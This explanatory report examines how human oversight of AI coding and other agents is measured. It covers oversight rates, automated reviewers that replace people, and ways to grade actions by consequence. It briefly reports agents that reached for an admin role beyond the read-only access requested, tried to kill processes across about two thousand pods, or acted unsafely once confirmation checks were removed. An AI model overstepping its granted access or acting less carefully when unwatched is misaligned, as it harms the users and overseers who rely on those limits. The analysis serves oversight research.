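# Weighting human oversight of AI agents by the consequence of each action

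## What does an oversight rate for AI agents count?

An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools to act, for example by running code, sending messages or changing records. The language model inside it can only produce text. *Forms of LLM-Integrated Applications from LLM-Chats to Autonomous AI Agent System* (2026) sets out how that text becomes an action: the model writes a call that names a tool and fills in its parameters, the software around the model carries out the call with whatever credentials it holds, and the result usually goes back to the model. One such exchange is a tool call. A chatbot answers a question and stops. An agent works in a loop, which Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* describes step by step: it plans, acts, observes the result and adjusts, until it finishes the task or needs something from a person. (Anthropic is the company that develops the Claude models.)

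Anyone who deploys an agent has reason to ask how much of this activity people supervise. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, define human oversight as a deliberate activity in which one or more people monitor a system and intervene when they see a risk that calls for it. An oversight rate reduces this to a fraction:

oversight rate = actions in which a person was involved ÷ all actions the agent took

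In this report, the denominator of an oversight rate is the number of actions, and each tool call is one action. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) uses the same unit because the company sees requests from its customers' software but cannot reliably join them into whole sessions.

The numerator is a bigger problem. In that study, 73% of a sample of 998,481 tool calls appeared to have a human in the loop "in some way", as judged by a Claude model that read the context around each call. Anthropic's researchers checked a portion by hand and found that the model was nearly always right when it found no human involvement but sometimes wrong when it found some. A transcript can contain the words of someone who isn't directing the agent, such as a customer whose message it is moderating, so 73% is an upper bound. "In some way" also covers both a person who approved the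 exact command and one who wrote some instructions and then left.

### A session of ten actions

Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to fix the problem that is making the checkout page's tests fail, then deploy the fix to production, the live system that customers use. Anthropic's guide to Claude Code, its coding agent, describes a shorter version of this job, in which the agent runs the tests, reads the error, finds and reads the relevant files, edits them and runs the tests again. The full job, including deployment, might take ten tool calls.

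| | Action | Manual mode | Auto mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Run the tests | Person approves | Classifier checks |
| 2 | Search the code for the failing function | No check | No check |
| 3 | Read the payment code | No check | No check |
| 4 | Read the test file | No check | No check |
| 5 | Read the deployment settings | No check | No check |
| 6 | Edit the payment code | Person approves | No check |
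| 7 | Add a test for the case that failed | Person approves | No check |
| 8 | Run the tests again | Person approves | Classifier checks |
| 9 | Commit the change and push it to the shared repository | Person approves | Classifier checks |
| 10 | Deploy the new version to production | Person approves | Classifier checks |

The last two columns show two Claude Code permission modes for a project with no special rules and all its files in one working folder. In Manual mode, only reads run without a person's approval, according to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*. Anthropic's *Tools reference* lists file edits and shell commands as needing permission, and running tests, pushing code and deploying are all shell commands. In auto mode, a second model, called the classifier, reviews actions instead of a person, except for reads and edits inside the working folder, which run without review.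 New interactive sessions now start in auto mode unless someone has chosen another mode.

The order of events in the ten-action session is realistic. In *SWE-chat* (2026), a study of almost two million tool calls from real users' coding-agent sessions, agents mostly searched and read at first, edited and built later, and often finished by committing or pushing the result. The ten-action session has too many reads and edits, though, since reads made up 14.7% of the calls in *SWE-chat* and edits 14.0%.

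### Who is involved, and when

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, treat user involvement as a spectrum from direct control to light supervision, with the user as operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) makes a similar point about the phrase "human in the loop", which can describe someone who set the goal, someone who confirmed a payment or someone who investigated the accident. Each of these people sees different information. Anyone computing an oversight rate has to decide which of them to count.

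The opening instruction is the earliest candidate. The developer asked for a deployment, which is a form of advance authorization. In auto mode, Anthropic's classifier blocks production deployments by default, but it can lift the block when the user's own message has named the action and the specific thing that makes it dangerous. So the developer did choose action 10, but before the agent had read any code and before the developer knew anything about the change that would go out to customers.

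People also set limits in advance. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers, one of whom kept a list of things the agent must never delete. But an agent can stay within its permissions and still do something its user never wanted. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, recommends that tools distinguish technical permission from the user's actual intention.

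Approving a plan falls between instruction and supervision. The agent lists the steps it intends to take, the person edits or accepts the list, and the agent proceeds. Counting by tool call almost hides this involvement. In the *SWE-chat* data, calls that present a plan for approval make up 0.1% of all tool calls, although one accepted plan may cover dozens of later calls.

When most people hear of a human in the loop, they probably picture approval before the action. The agent proposes a particular command and waits, and the person can refuse. People may read these requests less carefully after the first fifty, a problem usually called approval fatigue, but a person is still present, with the command on the screen, before anything is done. If the agent has already taken an irreversible step before it asks, *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* calls the exchange "notification rather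 than control".

A person can also watch the agent work and interrupt it. *Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent* (2026) calls this position "on the loop" and uses "in the loop" for approving every consequential action. In Claude Code, pressing Escape stops the running tool call. This also puts a person there at the moment of action, but only if they are watching. Most of the developers Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed seldom watched. They glanced at the agent's log, or skipped it and waited for the finished work. The interviews covered seventeen people, twelve of them at one company, so they can't establish how common this is, but they give a reason to distrust any rate that counts a person as paying attention just because they could interrupt.

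Interruptions are easier to count, and they unexpectedly become more common as users gain experience. In Anthropic's usage data, newer users of Claude Code let it run without manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Over roughly the same span of experience, interruptions rose from 5% of turns to around 9% (a turn is one stretch of work between the user's messages). Oversight would therefore appear to fall with experience if measured by approvals, but rise if measured by interruptions. Anthropic interprets the two trends as a change of strategy, from checking each step to stepping in when something looks wrong. That is plausible, though the company also notes that experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which need more correction. Counting interruptions also misses the oversight of someone who watches closely and sees nothing wrong.

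Dhanorkar and colleagues heard more about review after the fact than about any other form of oversight. One developer read and approved every line the agent wrote, while another, who was building throwaway demonstrations, was content to let it "run wild". Later review works well enough for actions 6 and 7 in the example, since a bad edit does little harm until someone ships it. Action 10, however, reaches customers before anyone reviews it. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) argues that when an action's irreversibility leaves an unacceptable risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, later review alone is insufficient and somebody must be able to intervene while the agent is acting.

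An automated reviewer is a model that approves or blocks an agent's proposed actions in place of a person. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, give an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions by Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, used inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed within the sandbox, a fenced-off area where the agent may act without asking. The other 720 needed approval, and the reviewer approved 713 and denied 7. After four of the denials the agent found a safer route, and after the other three it stopped and asked the user.

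With human reviewers, 7.2% of the 10,000 actions, or 720, would have gone to a person. With the automated reviewer, only 0.03% did. Anyone who counts the automated reviewer as oversight could still report a rate of 7.2%. OpenAI's documentation describes the feature as "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant". This is accurate in that the agent gains no new permissions, but the swap removes the person from 717 of the 720 decisions.

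Sources differ on whether automated checks count as human oversight. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes AI-assisted oversight among its forms of human oversight, alongside approval checkpoints, live monitoring and batch review. Gaube and colleagues use a narrower definition, which lets technology support the overseers but requires people to do the monitoring and intervening. The narrower definition seems right for a statistic that is meant to measure human involvement. Under it, only approval before the action and live monitoring always involve a person at the moment of action. An automated reviewer involves one only in the few cases it hands back. Publishers should still report automated checks, but separately.

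### The same session, counted twice

Suppose the session with the ten actions runs in auto mode while the developer watches all of it on screen. The opening instruction was specific enough that the classifier allows the deployment, so the developer is never asked for approval.

If involvement means that a person approved the action before it ran, the oversight rate is 0%, because the classifier checked four actions and nobody checked the other six.

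If involvement means that a person was watching and could have interrupted, the numerator is ten, and the oversight rate is 100%.

Both figures are correct and describe the same afternoon's work by the same developer. The gap is narrower in Manual mode, where the developer approves two test runs, two edits, the push and the deployment. That makes the rate 60% by the first definition and still 100% by the second. A published rate is therefore hard to interpret without a stated definition, and comparing the rates of two companies that define involvement differently would be misleading.

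### Sorting actions by consequence

Stating the definition solves only part of the problem, because the fraction still gives every action the same weight. In a session of ten actions, reading the deployment settings and deploying each count as a tenth. Such actions differ in three properties, each of which takes some work to grade.

Reversibility is how fully, quickly and easily people can undo an action's effects. Claude Code saves a copy of a file before editing it and can restore the old version, but Anthropic offers no such rewind for databases or deployments. Privilege is what an action's credentials permit the agent to do. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an agent that was asked to arrange read-only access to billing data and tried to use a role with full administrative control of the cloud account. Blast radius is how many people, systems or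 records an action can affect if it goes wrong. In another incident from the same announcement, an agent tried to kill processes across about two thousand pods, the units in which a computing cluster runs its programs.

The proposal is to sort an agent's actions into classes by likely consequence and to report the oversight of the serious ones separately. Sorting already has support as a way to decide where people should focus their attention. AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, advises its customers to divide agent actions into three risk tiers, keeping human review for irreversible or high-stakes decisions and letting routine work proceed. *Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent* examined a public collection of agent set-ups and found that 36% included human approval, mostly at steps that were destructive, financial, external or in production. Anthropic has made the automated reviewer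 its default but still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production themselves.

Reporting high-consequence actions separately from the others would apply the same sorting to the published figures. If oversight is defined as approval before the action, and the deployment is the only high-consequence action in the example, then the developer in Manual mode approved one of one high-consequence actions and five of the nine others. In auto mode the figures are zero of one and zero of nine. One action is too few for a meaningful rate, but a company with records of a hundred thousand such sessions could calculate the rate over a hundred thousand deployments.

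## Why does an average oversight rate say little about dangerous actions?

The study that produced the 73% figure shows that we can learn very little about dangerous actions from an average oversight rate. It is a fair test of this because it also tried to grade how dangerous each action was.

### What Anthropic measured

Anthropic drew its 998,481 tool calls at random from its public API, the interface through which customers' software uses Claude. The calls date from late 2025 and early 2026, and nearly half came from software engineering. Besides judging human involvement, the Claude model scored each action's risk and autonomy from 1 to 10. A risk of 1 meant that an error would have no consequences, and 10 covered actions that could cause substantial harm. Low autonomy meant that the agent seemed to be following explicit human instructions. The model had no fixed criteria for each level,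 so the researchers use the scores to compare actions and put little weight on any single score.

They then grouped similar actions into clusters and averaged the scores within each. Deploying bug fixes to live web applications, which is roughly action 10 in the checkout example, averaged 3.6 for risk and 4.8 for autonomy. Retrieving patients' medical records averaged 4.4 for risk. The highest average risk among the published examples was 6.0, for a cluster in which agents built hidden back doors to steal API keys, though Anthropic expects that many of the riskiest clusters were security tests. Averaging loses detail, since a mean of 3.6 for deployments can cover both a corrected spelling mistake and a change to how customers pay. They also excluded clusters with too few calls or customers, so a dangerous use peculiar to one company would not appear.

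Across the sample, 80% of calls came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, such as restricted permissions or a human approval requirement. Only 0.8% of the actions appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer.

Anthropic's post does not give the rate of human involvement for the 0.8% of calls judged irreversible, the number a reader worried about dangerous actions would want first. The company could presumably calculate it, since it had a model judge both involvement and irreversibility. The sample contains roughly 8,000 irreversible calls, enough to estimate their oversight rate to within about one percentage point if the labels were right. Labeling mistakes would probably affect the estimate more than the sample size would.

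The 73% figure has its own limits. The researchers saw each call in isolation, so they could not tell whether several harmless-looking calls might combine to cause harm. They also could not separate real use from tests. Sampling by call overrepresents agents that make long chains of calls, such as a coding agent that edits the same files repeatedly. The model tended to overreport human involvement, which raises the figure, but the figure misses any review that customers may do outside the transcript. The 73% is therefore an upper bound only on the human involvement visible around each call.

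Anthropic calls its headline numbers reassuring but correctly warns that "these averages can obscure deployments at the frontier", where risk and autonomy are highest.

### How much the average leaves open

In Anthropic's sample, a person was involved in about 729,000 calls, or 73%, and the other 270,000 had no apparent human involvement. About 8,000 calls were irreversible. The published average would be 73% whether people oversaw all 8,000 of them or none.

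The same reasoning works for any average. Let H be the average oversight rate and p the share of actions that are high-consequence, meaning that they fall in the top class of whatever scheme sorts them. Let D be the class-specific oversight rate for those actions, that is, the rate computed within their class alone, and let M be the rate for all the others. Then

H = p × D + (1 − p) × M

Someone who knows H and p still has two unknowns, D and M. But M has to lie between 0 and 1, which limits D. The lowest possible D occurs when people oversaw every one of the other actions (M = 1), since that leaves the least oversight for the dangerous ones. The highest occurs when they oversaw none of the others (M = 0). Solving for D in each case, and keeping D itself between 0 and 1, gives

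max(0, 1 − (1 − H) ÷ p) ≤ D ≤ min(1, H ÷ p)

With H = 0.73 and p = 0.008, the lower expression is −32.75 and the upper one is about 91, so D can be anything from 0% to 100%.

Irreversible actions are 0.8% of the total (p), so any average between 0.8% and 99.2% is compatible with every possible value of D. It therefore makes no difference here whether the true average is 73% or, because of the overcounting, closer to 60%. Even an average of 99% would leave the range of possible values just as wide. If the average were 99.8%, the 0.2% of actions that went without oversight could include a quarter of the irreversible ones, so we could be sure only that people oversaw at least 75% of those.

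The range narrows if high-consequence actions make up a larger share of the total, p, and that share depends partly on who classifies the actions. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, replayed recordings of agents working on standard test tasks and counted how often different rules would have required a person's approval. In runs without an attack, a rule aimed at high-severity actions would have required approval for 1,087 of 8,761 calls (12.4%). Their own rule, which also covers actions whose effects the agent cannot exactly undo, would have required it for 1,904 (21.7%). Changing the rule can therefore nearly double p on the same recordings. These figures do not show that Anthropic counted too few irreversible actions, because neither rule uses Anthropic's definition of irreversible and test tasks are not a sample of real use.

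The table shows the lowest possible value of D for each average, at three values of p. The highest possible value is always 100%.

| Average oversight rate (H) | p = 0.8% | p = 12.4% | p = 21.7% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 73% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 90% | 0% | 19% | 54% |
| 99% | 0% | 92% | 95% |
| 99.8% | 75% | 98% | 99% |

If humans oversee 73% of an agent's actions, every high-consequence action could still be among the other 27%, unless such actions make up more than 27% of the total. Defining "high-consequence" broadly enough to cover a third of all actions would guarantee that humans oversee some of them, but those could all be moderate ones, and the few really dangerous actions could still go without oversight.

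The extremes are unlikely, since people don't pick out irreversible actions in order to ignore them. But the available evidence suggests that attention might rise or fall with an action's consequence, so 73% could be too high or too low for dangerous actions. It would be the right estimate if people gave every action the same attention, because D would then equal H.

Anthropic found human involvement in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, and in 67% of calls on complex ones, such as writing a compiler or autonomously searching for unknown security flaws. It suggests that approving each step becomes less practical as the steps multiply, and that complex tasks may come disproportionately from experienced users, who give agents more freedom. If complex tasks are also the dangerous ones, D is probably below the average. But complexity is a poor proxy for danger.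 Writing a compiler can take thousands of steps without harming anyone, while a single call can send the wrong customer an email that nobody can take back.

People using chatbots seem to become more careful as the stakes rise. Shao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale*, studied 249,834 conversations on Claude's consumer website from April and May 2026. A model sorted the conversations into four classes, from private tasks that are fully reversible to tasks that are irreversible or have major public, financial or legal impact. From the lowest class to the highest, the share of conversations in which people used Claude's output unmodified fell from 21% to 13%, and conversation length rose from 6.5 turns to 12.4.

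The labels behind these results were only lightly tested. The team adjusted the instructions for each label until the model agreed with human labels on a sample of ten conversations. The sample also excludes agent products such as Claude Code, which is a more basic problem. Someone who gets a draft contract from a chatbot has to do something with it before it can affect anyone, so they have a chance to read it, whereas an agent can send the contract itself. Shao and colleagues' findings therefore don't show that people watch agents' serious actions more closely, but they make it unsafe to assume the opposite.

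D also depends on the product's design. Approval requests at destructive or financial steps would raise D above the average, and an automated reviewer at the same steps could bring it close to zero.

### Choosing the denominator

In OpenAI's illustrative snapshot of 10,000 Codex actions, three actions reached the user. The rate varies widely depending on which total those three are divided by.

| Denominator | Number of actions | Share that reached a person |
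|---|---|---|
| All actions | 10,000 | 0.03% |
| Actions leaving the sandbox | 720 | 0.42% |
| Actions the reviewer denied | 7 | 43% |

The largest of these rates is more than 1,400 times the smallest, though all of them describe the same three interruptions. Trębacz and colleagues report that the reviewer approved 99.1% of the actions that crossed the sandbox boundary, and that the "effective approval rate" on all actions was 99.93%. The second figure is higher because it also counts the actions that stayed inside the sandbox, which the reviewer never examined.

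None of the three denominators is the number of dangerous actions. Many of the actions that leave the sandbox are mundane network calls or simple Python scripts. The 7 denied actions are a closer measure, but they include only those the reviewer recognised as a problem. Any dangerous action it wrongly approved is among the other 713, and a dangerous action inside the sandbox would be among the 9,280 it did not see.

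The 43% is a poor measure of oversight of dangerous actions, because a worse reviewer could have produced a higher figure. If the reviewer had wrongly approved the four actions that the agent later replaced with something safer, it would have denied only three, and a person would have been involved after 100% of the denials.

The middle figure depends on how users configure the sandbox, as Trębacz and colleagues acknowledge. They found that a sizable minority of OpenAI's own users had allowed every command beginning with "python" to run outside the sandbox. If a rule like that exempted half of the 720 actions from review, but none of the three that reached the user, the oversight rate would double from 0.42% to 0.83%, even though the reviewer would be checking half as many actions.

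An oversight rate can also count only consequential decisions in its denominator. *Molecular LLM Agents* (2026), which covers agents for chemistry research, defines a human-intervention rate as the number of mandatory human gates divided by the number of consequential decisions in the workflow. If the agent read another thousand papers, this rate wouldn't change. However, someone still has to decide which decisions are consequential, and a mandatory gate shows only that the agent had to stop for a person, not how carefully that person looked.

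Counting decisions instead of tool calls can change the result just as much. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examines about 400,000 Claude Code sessions and reports that people made about 70% of the decisions about what to do and 20% of the decisions about how to do it. Each user message led to around ten actions by the agent. A company could truthfully describe such sessions as mostly directed by people or mostly directed by the agent, but neither description would show who checked a command that changed the production system.

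### When the mix of actions changes

Comparing average oversight rates from year to year can mislead a company even if it keeps the same definition and denominator. Suppose people oversee 70% of an agent's minor actions and 40% of its serious ones. A year later, those rates have risen to 72% and 45%, but the agent is handling more deployments and payments, so serious actions have grown from 1% to 20% of the total. The average oversight rate therefore falls from 69.7% to 66.6%, even though people oversee a larger share of both kinds of action.

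| | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight rate, minor actions | 70% | 72% |
| Oversight rate, serious actions | 40% | 45% |
| Serious actions as a share of all actions | 1% | 20% |
| Average oversight rate | 69.7% | 66.6% |

The first average is 0.99 × 70% + 0.01 × 40% = 69.7%, and the second is 0.80 × 72% + 0.20 × 45% = 66.6%. The average fell by about three points even though oversight improved in both classes. This is an example of Simpson's paradox, in which a trend that holds within every group reverses when the groups are combined. If serious actions had stayed at 1% of the total, the average would have risen to 71.7%, a gain of 2.0 points. Their larger share lowered the average by 5.1 points, more than twice that gain.

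Out of every 10,000 actions, the number of serious ones with no human involved rose from 60 in the first year to 1,100 in the second, so the second year was not necessarily safer and the average was not simply wrong. This increase matters to anyone worried about accidents, but neither class-specific rate shows it. A company that reports rates by class should therefore also report the number of actions in each class.

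The average can also improve while oversight of serious actions gets worse. If the agent did far more searching and reading after the second year in the table, serious actions could fall back to 1% of the total. If oversight of minor actions then stayed at 72% while oversight of serious ones dropped from 45% to 40%, the average would rise from 66.6% to 71.7%. A company could therefore publish its highest average so far even though its users had become less careful with payments.

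A jump from 1% to 20% is much larger than anything in the published data. Anthropic found that between October 2025 and April 2026, the share of Claude Code sessions devoted to operating software, which includes deploying, configuring and monitoring it, grew from 14% to 21%. The share devoted to fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19%. These are shares of sessions, not actions, and plenty of operating work is harmless. But if serious actions grew from 14% to 21% of all actions and the oversight rates changed as in the table, the average would still rise, but only from 65.8% to 66.3% instead of to 68.2%, hiding most of the improvement.

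The mix will probably keep changing. In its February study, Anthropic expected high-risk, highly autonomous agents to become more common as the use of agents spreads beyond software engineering.

### What an average is still good for

An average oversight rate is a reasonable measure of workload. Requests to approve a test run and requests to approve a deployment both interrupt someone, so counting them equally makes some sense for this purpose, even if the deployment should take longer to check.

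Two systems with similar accuracy can need quite different amounts of human review. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites an evaluation called READY, in which two systems were only 0.3 points apart in accuracy when they worked alone. To reach the same 76% reliability target, one needed human review at a rate of 39.2% and the other at 29.6%. The first system therefore needed about a third more reviews, which matters for staffing.

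Averages also show whether a change to a product has reduced interruptions. OpenAI's automated reviewer cut the number of times Codex stopped for a person by a factor of roughly 200, according to Trębacz and colleagues. Among Anthropic's own staff, human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per Claude Code session between August and December 2025, while the success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. That is good evidence that the agent needed less help, but it doesn't show whether the interventions that disappeared had been preventing serious mistakes.

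Waiting for people also slows agents down. *At Anthropic, AI agents wait on people 80% of the time* (Fortin, 2026), a software vendor's blog post, summarises an October study of Anthropic's workforce in which interactive sessions sat idle about 80% of the time, waiting for someone to answer. One engineer compared the work to looking after small children, who make as much noise about an unopened juice box as about a cut finger.

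Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) reports that users approve 93% of permission prompts. This is a useful measure of friction, because it means that most of the pauses ended with the agent doing what it had already proposed. But the figure would be the same whether the other 7% were dangerous commands or harmless ones that users misread.

The average oversight rate is a poor safety target. The easiest way for a company to raise it is to ask people about more actions, but *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* warns that someone who sees every tool call may miss the one consequential call among hundreds. The target would also give the company little reason to focus on irreversible calls. In Anthropic's sample, involving a person in one more of every hundred reversible calls would raise the average by about one percentage point. Involving a person in every irreversible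 call would raise it by only 0.8 points, even if nobody had overseen any of them before.

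## What makes one action more consequential than another?

The consequence of an action is the harm it could do if it went wrong, regardless of how likely that is. An agent that has deployed code correctly a thousand times could still take down the checkout page for every customer on the next attempt. Anthropic's sample singles out irreversible calls, but some irreversible actions are harmless, and an easily reversible one can do serious damage before someone undoes it.

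Six properties account for most of the difference in consequence between actions: reversibility, privilege, blast radius, the money at stake, the sensitivity of the data, and the effect on people outside the organisation. Official guidance uses several of them. Singapore's digital regulator, IMDA, advises organisations that an agent's risk depends partly on the scope and reversibility of its actions. Conventus Law's summary of IMDA's framework, *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, also lists exposure to sensitive data and links with external systems.

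### Reversibility

*R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026) proposes a method for deciding whether an AI system is fit to deploy. The method puts each of an agent's actions into one of four classes according to how reversible it is.

| Class | Definition in R-BED | Illustrative example |
|---|---|---|
| R0 | "no external effect" | Searching the code for a function |
| R1 | "automatically reversible" | Editing a file after the software has saved a copy |
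| R2 | "reversible only with effort or compensation" | Refunding a customer too much, then asking for the money back |
| R3 | "irreversible" | Publishing customers' home addresses |

Waghmare and Sufi's scheme has five classes, R0 to R4, so an R-number means little without the name of the scheme.

An action can be reversible in one sense and irreversible in another. In *AURA-Eval*, a test of whether agents notice risk, Shang, Androna and colleagues (2026) ask both whether "the bits" can be restored and whether anyone can take back the consequences in the world. The two answers are usually the same for a deleted draft, but they differ for an email that a customer has already read, even if the sender deletes every copy on the company's server. Similarly, if a key (a secret code that gives software access to a service) leaks, an engineer can cancel it within minutes but cannot take back the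 data that someone copied in the meantime.

Actions can also become harder to reverse over time. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026), which sorts the actions of financial agents into twelve classes, rates a trade "within a cancel window" as partially reversible. Once the window closes, the same trade is much harder to undo. Later changes by other people can complicate a reversal too. If an agent changes a customer's record at nine and a colleague updates it at ten, restoring the earlier copy erases the colleague's update.

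For these reasons Waghmare and Sufi treat reversibility as a "declared recovery contract". Whoever runs the system must supply the backups, the recovery commands and the protection for later changes, or an action labelled reversible may turn out to be permanent.

### Privilege and blast radius

Privilege depends on which operations a credential permits and on which resources. A scale for operations might run from reading to writing, deleting and changing other people's permissions. For resources, the cloud host Railway's access tokens, strings of characters that software presents to prove it has permission, provide a scale. Abdelwahab explains in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that the broadest tokens cover a customer's whole account, narrower ones a single workspace, and the narrowest a single project or one environment within it.

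An agent's privileges determine the worst a mistaken call can do. A call with a wrong argument can affect anything its token can access, whereas a correct call does the same thing with a broad token as with a narrow one. The permissions an action grants also matter. In its severity scale for agents, *Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (2026) defines privilege by whether the action gives someone else lasting access or otherwise expands what they can do. Making a contractor an administrator changes no customer data, but it allows any change the contractor might later make in that role.

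Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, point out that an agent can hold a valid token without having been given the authority for a particular request. The token is evidence that the agent is able to take an action, but only the person who set the task can decide whether that action is allowed.

Blast radius is easier to count. Because the range is so wide, a sensible scale goes up by multiples, such as one record, a hundred, ten thousand and a million. AURA-Eval usefully divides the count into "scale", which is the people, files or services that the action touches directly, and "system dependency", which is everything that relies on them. An agent that introduces a mistake into a company-wide email template has touched only one file, but every message built from that template will contain the mistake.

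Assessing each call separately can miss a large combined effect. An agent can read 50,000 customer records through separate calls, each with a blast radius of one record. Surapani and colleagues list limiting the combined effect of many permitted calls among the main unsolved problems in controlling agents' access.

### Money, sensitive data and outsiders

Financial actions can be compared by amount, but the amount transferred is usually not the amount lost. Srivastava measures loss against what would have happened otherwise. If an agent refunds $500 to a customer who was owed $450, the company has lost $50. Nobody knows the right figure before the refund goes out, so the only safe way to rank actions in advance is by the largest amount the agent could send.

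The sensitivity of data is the harm that would follow if the wrong person saw it or somebody corrupted it. A rough scale runs from published information to internal documents, then personal details, then health records and passwords. Passwords are hard to place on this scale because their sensitivity comes entirely from what they unlock. A password to the payroll system, for example, is far more sensitive than one to a test server with invented customers.

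The last property is whether the effects reach people outside the organisation. *Beyond Attack-Success Rate* distinguishes effects that stay within the user's own files from those that reach another party, an external address or something shared. The finance scheme makes a similar distinction when it rates drafting an email for a person as "fully reversible" and notifying a customer as "hard to reverse".

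Harm to outsiders should be a separate dimension because, unlike the user, they didn't choose the agent, can't see its logs, and may never learn that software made the mistake. Some outsiders are also easier to hurt than others. AURA-Eval's "target susceptibility" accounts for a person's age, technical knowledge and power relative to others, so the same misleading message counts as more serious if it goes to a child.

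### AURA-Eval's six dimensions

Shang and colleagues don't number the levels of their dimensions. They define each by a contrast between low and high risk.

| Dimension | What it covers | Lower risk | Higher risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm intensity | What the action itself delivers, moves or exposes | A message with a scheduling error | A message with leaked credentials |
| Scale | How many people or things it directly touches | One recipient | All employees |
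| Target susceptibility | How sensitive or defenceless the affected party is | Operational logs | Protected health records |
| System dependency | How much else relies on the affected component | A personal draft | A company-wide email template |
| Oversight | Whether anyone can stop the action before it takes effect | A mandatory confirmation prompt | Automatic execution without review |
| Reversibility | Whether anyone can restore the earlier state | A soft-deleted file | Confidential information made public |

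Harm intensity covers the amount of money at stake, such as whether a transfer is for $500 or $500,000. Privilege is not a separate factor, and the researchers specifically exclude it from oversight, so an agent with full administrative access still counts as well overseen if it has to wait for confirmation. Data sensitivity falls under two factors. Exposing authentication keys instead of logs raises harm intensity, whereas exposing health records instead of logs raises target susceptibility. Two people applying these definitions could reasonably classify the same leak differently.

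The test has 1,249 items, edited from 157 recordings of agents at work. Most items change one feature of the situation, such as the number of people affected, and keep the rest as stable as possible. Each item stops at a decision point, and the model under test has to produce the next step. Three other models then judge whether that step is safe.

Some models that acted safely in the original situation acted unsafely in the edited one. Removing the check before execution made 45 of 86 safe responses (52.3%) unsafe, and increasing the scale made 14 of 78 (17.9%) unsafe. In one case, models at first held back from sending customers' personal data outside the company, but sent it when the user had approved the sharing in advance and was no longer available.

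That case is debatable, since some people would say that advance approval still counts as approval. The judges are also imperfect, and agreed with human reviewers about whether an action was safe in 78.6% of a validation sample. Still, the experiment gives some reason to doubt that an agent will slow down by itself whenever the stakes rise.

A company that wants to measure how often people oversee its serious actions has to decide which actions are serious without considering who oversees them. Suppose it puts actions such as deployments in a lower class because a person approves them. The top class would then contain mostly actions that nobody approves, and the oversight rate for that class would be close to zero however careful the company was. Oversight is still a sensible dimension for testing agents.

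### Actions that score high on one dimension

The dimensions often increase together. During the development of AURA-Eval, human auditors found that edits meant to change one dimension sometimes changed another. But an action can also be high on one dimension and very low on another.

When an agent schedules an announcement to 20,000 employees for the next morning, the action has a large blast radius, but anyone with access can cancel it until the message is sent. Permanently deleting a cache file, a temporary copy that a program keeps to save time, has a small blast radius and can't be undone, but nobody needs to undo it because the program will make another copy.

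Reading a patient's medical record without good reason is harder to classify because it leaves the database unchanged but takes away privacy that a backup can't restore. Judged by its effect on the database, the action looks like R0, and the finance scheme lists "n/a" for how hard a read is to undo. The loss of privacy may be why retrieving patients' records had a higher average risk score than deploying bug fixes in the Anthropic study, even though only the deployment changes a live system.

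R-BED deals with this by keeping a record of possible harms alongside its classes for actions. Its worked example is an invented customer-service agent that can read accounts and issue refunds. Srivastava rates an unauthorised refund and the disclosure of one customer's data to another as moderate harms, but the refund is partially reversible and the disclosure is irreversible. R-BED counts any severe or irreversible harm as "high-consequence", so in this example reading an account is a more serious matter than issuing a refund.

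The word "or" in that rule makes it cautious, perhaps too cautious. Read literally, the rule would cover any permanent loss, however trivial. A missing cache file arguably isn't a harm, but many small permanent things are, such as a mildly confusing email to one customer. A company that applied the rule strictly might fill its top class with such emails.

### What a single grade hides

Every way of merging the dimensions into one grade makes some very different actions look alike. A single grade would still be convenient, because software has to either ask a person or go ahead, and a manager comparing forty tools would rather read one column than six. The table scores four actions from 0 to 3 on three dimensions and then combines the scores in the three obvious ways.

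| Action | Hard to undo | Blast radius | Sensitivity | Sum | Highest | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule an announcement to all staff | 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Permanently delete a cache file | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Read one patient's record without good reason | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Delete the customer database and its backups | 3 | 3 | 3 | 9 | 3 | 27 |

Adding the scores ties the medical record with the cache file, and taking the highest score ties the cache file with the customer database. Multiplying gives the medical record a zero, the same as an action with no consequence. Different scores would avoid these ties but create others.

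The ratings are also only ranks. A 2 for blast radius is worse than a 1, but not necessarily twice as bad, and not necessarily equivalent to a 2 for sensitivity. Srivastava therefore rules out multiplying the ratings and does not produce an overall score.

Published schemes have similar problems. The finance scheme ranks its twelve classes by reversibility and consequence together, and it puts external communication ("hard to reverse") one place below bounded transactions ("partially reversible"). There may be good reasons for that order, but readers can't tell what they are from the rank alone. *Beyond Attack-Success Rate* reserves its top level for sequences of two or more consequential actions that increase in severity, such as stealing data and then deleting it, so no single action can reach that level, however much it destroys.

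An engineer also can't tell from a single grade what to fix. An action that is serious because nobody can undo it needs a recovery period, while one that is serious because the agent's credential is too broad needs a narrower credential. A recovery period wouldn't prevent the broad credential from exposing data. A company can still use a single grade to decide when the agent must stop and ask, if it also keeps the separate ratings.

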